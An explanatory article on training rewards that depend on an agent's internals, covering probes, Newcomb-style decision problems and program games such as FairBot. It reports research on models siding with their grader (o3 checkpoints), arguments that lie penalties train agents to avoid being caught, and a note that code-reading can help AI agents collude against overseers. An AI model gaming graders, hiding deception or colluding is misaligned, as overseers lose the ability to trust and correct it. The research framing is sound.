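# Training environments whose payoffs depend on an agent's internals rather than its actions

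## What does it mean to pay an agent for its internals?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine learning system by trial and reward. The system, called the agent, faces a situation, acts, and receives a numerical score. Training then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score almost always depends only on the agent's actions. For example, a chess program gets a point for winning, and a language model gets one when its answer to a math problem matches the reference answer.

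Some training environments also score what the agent is, or what happens inside it while it acts. An AI system is software, so developers can record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer and make the reward depend on them. Economists and game theorists have studied similar arrangements, in which one party's payoff depends partly on a disposition or plan that someone else can check.

### Rewards for actions

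An ordinary reward is a function $R(s, a)$ of the situation $s$ and the action $a$. For a language model, $s$ is the prompt and $a$ is the reply. Many training programs treat the whole reply as one action, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook. The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the probability of each action in each situation. The $\theta$ stands for the weights of the neural network, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set by training and determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

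Developers usually train language models on rewards with a policy gradient method. The model samples an action, the reward function scores it, and the weights move according to

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make action $a$ more likely. The number $\Psi$ measures how good the action was, often as its reward minus the average reward of comparable samples. Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25. The right answer gets $\Psi = 0.75$ and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer gets $\Psi = -0.25$ and becomes less likely.

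Many developers have added a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started:

$$R(s, a) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally a copy saved before reinforcement learning began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference. The training program estimates it from text the model has just sampled, using the difference between the text's log-probabilities under the two models. The penalty is no longer universal. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from 2026, lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained without it.

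### Adding the internals

An internals-dependent reward has one more argument, $R(s, a, z)$, where $z$ is the agent's code or weights, its activations, or its reasoning trace. Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output, and unlike the weights, they change with every prompt. They are hard to interpret. A language model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies encoded in these computations as inscrutable to the model's developers. The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It is easy to read, but it counts as internal here because it comes before the final action.

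To get a usable number from activations, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that detects one concept in them. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, describes the usual method. Researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activations at each layer as a list of numbers, and label each list for the feature they care about. They then fit a linear function, $w \cdot z + b$, that predicts the label from the activations. A probe for deception would need runs labelled honest and deceptive. A successful fit shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes with them, as Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Features as Rewards*.

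A payoff depends on an agent's internals if two agents that act identically in the same situation can receive different payoffs. In symbols, $R(s, a, z) \neq R(s, a, z')$ for some internals $z$ and $z'$, where $s$ is the situation and $a$ is the action.

Suppose two systems answer the question "What is 17 × 24?" The first multiplies, while the second recalls the answer from a leaked answer key. Both reply 408, so a reward for correct answers gives each of them 1. Now suppose a probe reads a system's internals $z$ and estimates the probability $p(z)$ that its answer came from memory, and the developer changes the reward to 1 for a correct answer minus half of $p(z)$. If $p(z)$ is 0.1 for the first system and 0.9 for the second, they receive 0.95 and 0.55 for the same reply.

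Real models can have something like the leaked key, because test questions find their way into training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes solved problems from MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions in several languages, with the whole reasoning trace removed. They might have calculated the answers silently or remembered them. To tell which, the researchers changed the meaning of the questions, expecting that a system relying on memory would tend to repeat the old answer. (If the two systems above were asked for 17 × 25, the first would say 425, while the second may well say 408 again.) *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced memorised answers in the Qwen2.5-Math models to particular layers of the network. Interfering with those layers lowered scores on leaked benchmarks but not on clean ones.

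It is less certain that a probe could do the job in the example. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) found linear features, in four models and across six datasets, that separate reasoning from recall. But the researchers extracted them by comparing questions that call for reasoning with questions that call for memory. It is harder to tell whether a model reasoned or recalled when the question and answer are the same in both cases. It is also unclear what should count as memorisation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines it as near-exact reproduction of text seen before, and warns against counting every correct recall as memorisation.

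Some rewards seem to depend on an agent's internals but mostly do not. The KL penalty can differ between two models that write the same sentence, because they may have given it different probabilities. But if "act identically" means having the same probabilities for every possible action, then models that act identically receive the same penalty. This is the more useful reading, since those probabilities govern conduct over many trials. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used a reward that also depends only on actions. They trained a language model to fix its own false claims and used probes to score the fixes. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, which was saved and never updated, as it processed the trained model's text. Two trained models that wrote the same correction would therefore get the same probe score even if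 their internals differed, so for the model in training this is an ordinary $R(s, a)$.

Weight decay is a standard training penalty that grows with the size of a network's weights. Two networks with identical outputs can receive different penalties, so the payoff depends on their internals, even though people don't usually think of weight decay as rewarding character.

Evolution may already have produced rewards that depend on an agent's internals. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all rewards in the technical literature are behaviorist, with rewards for curiosity among the exceptions. Byrnes argues that human social drives are another exception. For example, a person who realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels rewarded immediately,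 just from thinking about it.

### Why look inside at all?

One reason to reward an agent for its internals is that they may predict what it will do in situations where nobody is scoring it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. An agent that had learned to seek the coin would have behaved the same way during training.

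Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied a more worrying version, in which a model pursues whatever it believes its grader rewards. They took checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader favoured a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, favoured the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The gap between the two copies' behaviour shows how far the model sides with the grader, and this gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. Similarly, in a test where finishing the task meant breaking a promise, the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early one's on what it believed the grader wanted.

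This experiment changed a model's belief and observed its behavior, without reading its activations. It is still good evidence that differences an ordinary reward misses can matter later, since an aligned model and a reward-seeking one may behave identically as long as a grader is watching. Byrnes takes this worry further, arguing that a penalty for lying becomes a penalty for getting caught when it depends on what the grader can see, and expects agents trained this way to end up scheming. No experiment has settled this argument about future systems, but $R(s, a)$ does fail to distinguish agents that take the same actions for different reasons.

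The other reason to look at an agent's internals is that they may matter in themselves. Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper is the classic example. In the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*, a prudent merchant charges an inexperienced customer the same fixed price as everyone else because that is better for a busy shop. Duty requires him to charge that price, but Kant thinks the act lacks moral worth because the merchant acted from self-interest rather than duty.

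The shopkeeper's motive is useful for prediction too, since a merchant who is honest for profit may cheat when cheating is more profitable. To isolate the second reason, we need a case with nothing left to predict. Suppose the leaked answer key covered every question anyone could ever ask. No edited question would then separate the system that calculates from the system that looks up answers. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour while one was intelligent and the other was not, because of how each processed information.

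Block thought that some internal differences don't matter. He wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved just as humans do but had very different psychological mechanisms. So anyone who rewards an agent for its internals on this ground has to say which differences matter and why. Other philosophers reject the ground altogether, at least for intelligence. Hanoch Ben-Yami replied in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the linguistic behaviour of Block's imagined machine reveals its lack of intelligence, and that its inner processes are irrelevant.

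The two reasons require different evidence. A developer who wants to predict an agent's behaviour can judge a probe by how well it does that, and replace it with good behavioural tests if those are easier to run. If a motive matters in itself, no behavioural test can fully replace a reading of it, and the reading has to be accurate even where the motive makes no difference to what the agent does. Most of the machine learning work is motivated by prediction, though the phrase "doing the right thing for the right reasons" can easily refer to either reason.

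### Auditing and paying

Rewarding an agent for its internals means making its training reward depend on a reading of its internal state $z$. In an audit, the training reward stays $R(s, a)$, and someone reads $z$ separately to decide whether to release the model or investigate it further. The same probe can be used in both cases, but only including its reading in the reward creates a direct incentive during training to change whatever the probe measures. Training can then improve the reading without changing the model's conduct.

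In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda distinguishes several ways to use internals in training. A developer can add a probe's score to the training loss and compute gradients through the probe, so that the update follows the direction in weight space that changes the score fastest. The developer can instead add the score to the reward in reinforcement learning, in which case the policy gradient uses only the score's value and no information about how the probe computed it. A developer can also alter activations directly during training, such as by deleting an unwanted concept, but this is an intervention rather than a payment.

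Nanda favours research on all of these. The strongest opposing concern, in Nanda's view, is that interpretability should be used only to test models, not to train them, because a detector that has shaped a model may no longer be able to audit it. Whether and when developers may legitimately train on internals is still disputed.

Auditing a model's internals can amount to rewarding them. Suppose a developer trains ten models, audits each with a probe, and releases the one with the best reading. No reward function included the probe, but the developer still selected on its readings. Auditing is distinct from rewarding only while the results have little influence on which models the developer keeps.

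### When there is more than one agent

So far one party has set the reward and another has earned it. Game theory is the study of situations in which an agent's payoff also depends on what other agents do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in *Equilibrium points in n-person games* (1950) as a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

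The Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, shows that an equilibrium can be bad for every player. Two players, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
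| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 1 when both could have had 3.

The payoffs in this table depend only on the players' moves. But suppose B can read A's code before choosing, as in the program games that theorists have built on the dilemma. B might cooperate with a program that would punish defection and defect against one that always cooperates. Both programs cooperate with B, but the first earns 3 and the second earns 0.

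## Can it be rational to become the kind of agent that is rewarded?

If B can read A's code before choosing, A's reward depends on what sort of program A is. A therefore benefits from having whichever disposition, or settled tendency to act in a certain way, brings the most reward. But the reward may arrive before the act that the disposition leads to, and by then the act may only leave A worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would still perform the act, and about whether an agent that would not could have got the reward at all.

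### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. At midnight tonight, a brain scanner you have every reason to trust will check whether you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. If it finds that you do, the billionaire will pay you a million dollars in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have been paid.

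Forming this intention is hard because you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink tomorrow afternoon and a good reason not to. By then, drinking cannot affect the money. If you plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will not detect an intention. You could give yourself a reason by hiring a hitman to kill you if you fail to drink, but the contract rules out such outside incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

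You would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire, so fear of the toxin is not what stops you from intending to drink it. Kavka explained that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, so people cannot simply order themselves to form one at midnight. Here the million dollars gives you a strong reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that we cannot intend whatever we want, just as we cannot believe whatever we want. Wapner (2024) modeled the offer mathematically in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* and found the same conflict, because the action that is optimal in the model is irrational.

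If Kavka is right, a reward for an internal state can fail to produce that state even when the detector is perfect and the agent wants the reward, because the agent can't adopt the state at will. Training is less constrained than the person in Kavka's puzzle because it changes the agent's weights from outside, much as a hypnotist could implant the intention if the contract didn't forbid it.

### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

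In other cases, the reward depends on a predicted act rather than an intention. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which Nozick (1969) introduced in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. You can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor you have every reason to trust has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would one-box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would two-box.

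Suppose her predictions are right with probability $p$, whichever choice you make. Then the expected payoffs, conditional on each choice, are

$$\text{one-boxing: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad\quad \text{two-boxing: } 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000.$$

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which makes one-boxing worth 990,000 dollars and two-boxing 11,000. If $p$ is the predictor's accuracy, the two are equal when $2p = 1.001$, so one-boxing has the higher conditional payoff whenever $p$ is above 0.5005, slightly better than a coin toss.

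You can also calculate the expected payoffs another way. The opaque box is already full or empty, and your choice can't change that. Let $q$ be the probability that it is full. One-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ dollars and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$ dollars, so two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars whatever $q$ is.

According to evidential decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what the opaque box contains, so it takes only that box. According to causal decision theory, a rational agent counts only what its choice would cause, so it takes both boxes.

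Causal and evidential agents both do badly in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, you are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her 1,000 dollars on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once you are in the city, you gain nothing by paying, so a causal agent would keep the money. So would an evidential agent, who already knows that the rescue has happened. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave them behind.

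If being left to die counts as a loss of a million dollars, and the driver is also right 99% of the time about honest people, someone who would pay expects to lose $0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}990$ dollars. Someone who would not pay, and lies about it, expects to lose 990,000 dollars. It is therefore better to be someone who would pay, even though paying is a pure loss when the time comes.

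### Judging the act or the disposition

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so clever, they aren't rich. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered for the two-boxers that "the riches were reserved for the irrational" and that they never had a choice about the million. The box was already empty when they chose, and leaving the 1,000 dollars behind would not have filled it.

Lewis argued that this can't persuade a one-boxer. In his example, the predictor instead announces that she will put a million dollars in the box for anyone who chooses irrationally by the one-boxer's standard. If people believe her, choosing that way becomes good evidence of getting the million, which makes the choice rational by that same standard, so the story contradicts itself. Lewis called the result a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently deny that a predictor could openly reward irrationality,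 while two-boxers can consistently say that Newcomb's predictor does.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) shifts attention from acts to dispositions. It compares a straightforward maximiser, who always makes the choice that benefits them most, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people likely to cooperate in return even when defecting would benefit them more. People are not fully transparent, but others can often tell which sort they are.

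The payoffs in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma table determine how accurate this reading has to be. Suppose your partner is a constrained maximiser who reads your disposition correctly with probability $r$. If you are also a constrained maximiser and know that your partner is one, you cooperate and expect $3r$, since your partner defects when they misread you. If you are a straightforward maximiser, you defect and expect $r + 5(1-r) = 5 - 4r$. Constrained maximisers therefore do better when $r$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

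Gauthier then argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. The hitchhiker should therefore pay the driver, and anyone who manages to win Kavka's million by intending to drink should drink. This inference is the controversial part of his argument. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, prefers to assess acts and dispositions separately. A disposition to cooperate may be the right one to have even when defecting is the right act. On this view, the hitchhiker who pays acts irrationally, but from a disposition that it was rational to have.

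Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid a separate stage at which the agent acquires a disposition. Their functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. An accurate predictor has, in effect, already computed the same function, just as two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. When an agent following this theory considers taking both boxes, it supposes that the predictor would have predicted that choice, so it takes one box. It pays Parfit's driver for the same reason.

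This differs from treating every correlation as something the agent controls. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, but a functional agent smokes because the lesion does not depend on any model of its decision.

The predictor's accuracy still matters. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can do a million dollars' worth of damage, but acts only if she predicts that the victim will pay 1,000 dollars to prevent it. If she wrongly predicts that 0.09% of people who would refuse will pay, refusing costs 900 dollars on average, compared with 1,000 for someone who always pays. The functional agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter. If her error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay.

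MacAskill's most striking objection is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs 100 dollars to take. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box, and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. A functional agent takes the left-hand box. Abram Demski, an AI researcher who had commented on MacAskill's draft, replied that we should evaluate a policy from before the prediction, when the outcome was still uncertain. At that point, a policy of going left saves 100 dollars almost every time, and the risk of death outweighs this only for someone who values their life at more than $10^{26}$ dollars. But the person looking at the bomb already knows exactly what each choice will bring, and MacAskill thinks that anyone who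 knows this should pick the better outcome. They disagree about whether information that arrives after the prediction should change the choice.

Functional decision theory also needs an account of what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account, and Soares and Levinstein, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that the theory needs a way to judge how similar two algorithms are. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal, regards the lack of such an account as a serious gap. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that anything follows from a falsehood in ordinary mathematics, so the false supposition that the function recommends two-boxing would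 imply both that the box is empty and that it is full.

### Which problems are fair?

The agents that make the most money are not necessarily the most rational. A predictor could reward people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would take this as a reason to make decisions alphabetically. Two-boxers think Newcomb's problem is rigged in a similar way.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that only fair problems should count when comparing decision theories. Informally, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. A predictor may respond to what the agent would do, but not to how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor will pay anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. In reinforcement learning notation, a fair payoff can depend on the agent's policy $\pi$, but two agents with the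 same policy must have the same expected payoff whatever their internals $z$. The predictor can read $z$ if she uses it only to work out $\pi$.

A fine on users of a named decision theory clearly fails this test. Suppose people choose between $1 and $100, and a scanner fines causal decision theorists $1,000. Everyone takes the $100, but the causal decision theorists end up $900 poorer, and they could not have avoided the fine by choosing differently. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that causal decision theory does worse here, but deny that this shows which theory is better for making decisions.

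Payoffs that depend on an agent's type matter to somebody deciding what kind of agent to build. Schwarz imagines a world that offers functional agents only bad options and causal agents excellent ones. A functional agent can't escape the penalty by choosing well, so an engineer who wanted an agent to prosper there would be wise not to build a functional one. MacAskill makes the same point about a world that burns functional decision theorists at the stake.

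The toxin puzzle fails the test too, though less obviously. Suppose two people will both drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon, but only one of them intends to when midnight comes. The other will drink it by mistake, thinking it is lemonade. They behave identically, but the billionaire pays only the first. Two people who don't drink can also be paid differently. One sincerely intends at midnight to drink the toxin, unexpectedly has second thoughts in the morning, and keeps the million, while the other never intends to drink and gets nothing.

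If the billionaire paid for a prediction that the agent would drink the toxin, rather than for the intention to drink it, the puzzle would be a version of Parfit's hitchhiker and would count as fair. A functional agent would then drink the toxin if the prediction was accurate enough. The original puzzle is therefore unfair only because an agent can intend to drink and then not do so. Kavka's account limits this, since nobody can intend to drink while planning not to, but it still allows for mistakes and unplanned changes of mind.

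Critics doubt that the test can settle anything. Schwarz argues that a causal decision theorist will call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Anyone who counts the prediction as part of the agent's "behaviour" has already sided with the one-boxer. MacAskill thinks that saying a theory does best on fair problems is a weak argument if one can't define a fair problem.

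Yudkowsky and Soares themselves raise a further difficulty with a game that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of a certain functional agent. The payoff depends only on what the player does, so the game seems to qualify as fair. Yet that functional agent always loses, while other agents may win. The game seems unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, but they have no principled way to exclude it.

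The test also excludes much of what developers would like to do with a model's internals. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as unfair to punish an agent in one problem for what it would do in another. A developer does this by reading a model's activations to predict how it will behave when nobody is scoring it, then rewarding or punishing it for that predicted behavior. Failing the test doesn't make the practice wrong, because the test is a rule for comparing decision theories, and the moral and legal objections to punishing thought are a separate matter.

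### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

An agent in training usually adjusts its behaviour to whatever has earned reward, rather than choosing a decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the environment responds to such an agent's policy as well as its actions. In the paper's example, a company tests careful and aggressive driving in a self-driving car on random days. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using that day, and careful driving looks best. Once the company deploys a car that is always careful, drivers learn that they can cut it off, and its journeys take longer.

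In a Newcomblike decision process, as Bell and colleagues define it, rewards and transitions between situations can depend directly on the policy $\pi$. Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small numbers. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent one-boxes. The predictor knows $x$ but not the choice the agent will make on a particular occasion, and she fills the opaque box with probability $x$. The opaque box is worth 10 when full and the transparent box is always worth 5, so the expected rewards are

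$$q(\text{one-box}) = 10x, \qquad q(\text{two-box}) = 10x + 5.$$

Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing at every value of $x$, the agent's probability of one-boxing. But the agent's expected payoff is $x \cdot 10x + (1-x)(10x+5) = 5 + 5x$, which rises from 5 if it always two-boxes to 10 if it always one-boxes.

Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward that each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that, under broad conditions, such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward when the environment is responding to that policy. In outline, the proof is that if a learner settled on a policy under which another action brought more reward, it would discover this by occasionally trying that action, and would move away from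 the policy.

Always one-boxing is optimal but not ratifiable, because when $x = 1$ the box is full and taking both boxes would earn 15 instead of 10. The only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, so a value-based learner that keeps exploring will end up with 5 if it converges. If it stops exploring, it may never discover that two-boxing would earn more, and so may keep one-boxing. The same reasoning applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who follows the learner's own policy. In that game, a policy is ratifiable only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, so the learner can settle only on defection, for a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

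The best policy is sometimes ratifiable. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts your policy and waits in the city where he expects to find you. The best policy is to choose between the two cities at random with equal probability, which is also the only ratifiable policy. But learners may not find it. An "ε-greedy" learner, which takes the action it estimates to be best except for occasional random exploration, never mixes evenly and so never converges. In experiments on a lopsided version of the problem, Bell and colleagues found that a learner whose choices vary more smoothly with its estimates reliably reached the best policy if its randomness faded slowly enough. They also constructed a three-action problem in which even this kind of learner almost surely fails to converge.

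The results depend on what the predictor can predict. If she predicts the actual choice with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way that surprises her, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem in which one-boxing is followed by more money than two-boxing, so a standard learner will come to prefer it. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may be able to predict its probabilities but not each random draw.

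They leave policy gradient methods to later work, but the calculation for Newcomb's problem is short. Raising $x$ shifts probability from two-boxing to one-boxing, which changes expected reward at a rate of $-5$, and makes the predictor more likely to fill the opaque box, which changes it at a rate of $+10$. The total is $+5$, so the agent should one-box more. The standard update includes only the $-5$, because it compares sampled actions while the policy stays the same. The predictor's response raises the expected reward of both actions equally, so it cancels when the training program subtracts the average. The update therefore pushes the agent towards two-boxing. A bonus that a developer gives to a whole policy, equally for every sample, would cancel in the same way.

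A learner can avoid this by assigning values to whole policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest conditional expected reward, which is one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but they think it is not yet clear how practical this is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent for Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward among the possibilities it considers. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) let the environment simulate the agent, so rewards can depend on what the agent would have done in situations it never meets. They argue that an agent can do well across many such environments only if it considers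 its own hypothetical behaviour.

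## What can agents achieve when they can read one another's code?

In Newcomb's problem, only the predictor can read the other party. When two programs can read each other's code and each has something to gain, new outcomes become stable. Programs that would both defect in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a different program. The same ability can help AI agents collude against the people who oversee them.

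### Program games

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to J. V. Howard's work of 1988 and its formal development to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. It starts from an ordinary two-player game, in which player $i$ chooses an action and receives a payoff $u_i(a_1, a_2)$. In the program game, each player instead submits a program $\pi_i$ from some set $\Sigma$, and the program acts on the player's behalf. Each program receives the other's source code as input. If $\text{run}(\pi_1 \| \pi_2)$ is the action that $\pi_1$ outputs after reading $\pi_2$, then player $i$'s payoff is

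$$U_i(\pi_1, \pi_2) = u_i\big(\text{run}(\pi_1 \| \pi_2),\ \text{run}(\pi_2 \| \pi_1)\big).$$

A program equilibrium is a pair $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ from which neither player gains by switching to another program alone. For player 1 this means

$$U_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \geq U_1(\pi, \pi_2^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Sigma,$$

and the same must hold for player 2. The definition assumes that every program in $\Sigma$ eventually outputs an action, whatever code it reads.

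This is a Nash equilibrium in which the choices are programs. If you switch to a different program, your partner's program stays the same, but it reads your new one and may act differently, whereas in the ordinary game your partner's action stays the same when you change yours.

The examples below use the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when programs can read one another's code, because a program that always defects ignores what it reads, and the best reply to it is to defect.

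### Cooperating with exact copies

The earliest cooperative solution is a program now known as CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

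Cooperation is fragile when it depends on the players' programs having identical text. Caspar Oesterheld, who has written much of the recent work on program games, said in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that one extra space would break it, as would one player writing the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The players have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is hard if they write complicated programs independently and at different times.

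CliqueBot also provides a clear example of a payoff that depends on internals. Suppose a program with different text cooperates with CliqueBot and defects against everything else, just as CliqueBot does. When the two meet, the program cooperates but CliqueBot defects, so the program gets 0, where an exact copy would get 3.

### Cooperating on proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious way is to run the other program and copy its action, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program finishes.

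In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) describe programs that prove facts about an opponent's code instead of running it. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs by encoding the programs as numbers.

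If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent can therefore get at most 3 from FairBot. So if two FairBots cooperate with each other, neither player can do better by switching programs.

It isn't obvious that they cooperate. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular, and mutual defection seems just as consistent. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that they do cooperate. If $\Box P$ means "there is a proof of $P$", then $\Box P \to P$ means that if the proof system proves $P$, then $P$ is true. No consistent system of this kind can prove $\Box P \to P$ for every statement $P$. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove $\Box P \to P$ for some particular $P$, then it can also prove $P$.

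Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then goes as follows:

1. From the programs' code, $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. Combining these, $(\Box A \land \Box B) \to (A \land B)$.
3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" also gives a proof of each part, so $\Box(A \land B) \to (\Box A \land \Box B)$.
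4. Steps 2 and 3 together give $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$.
5. Peano arithmetic can prove everything so far. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove $A \land B$.
6. Each FairBot's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Step 5 uses Löb's theorem, which can seem surprising but has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to $\Box L \to P$. Suppose $L$ has a proof. Then $\Box L \to P$ has one too, and so does $\Box L$, because the system can check the proof of $L$. Together these give a proof of $P$. This reasoning can be formalized in the system, so the system proves $\Box L \to \Box P$. If it also proves $\Box P \to P$, then it proves $\Box L \to P$. This is equivalent to $L$, so the system proves $L$ and therefore $P$.

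The two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use somewhat different proof systems. They can also cooperate in limited time. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length, and two such FairBots cooperate once their limits are high enough.

The outcome depends heavily on what each program tries to prove. CupodBot (short for "cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it can prove that the other program will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more forgiving than FairBot's. The argument above works equally well with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so the two programs prove that they will both defect.

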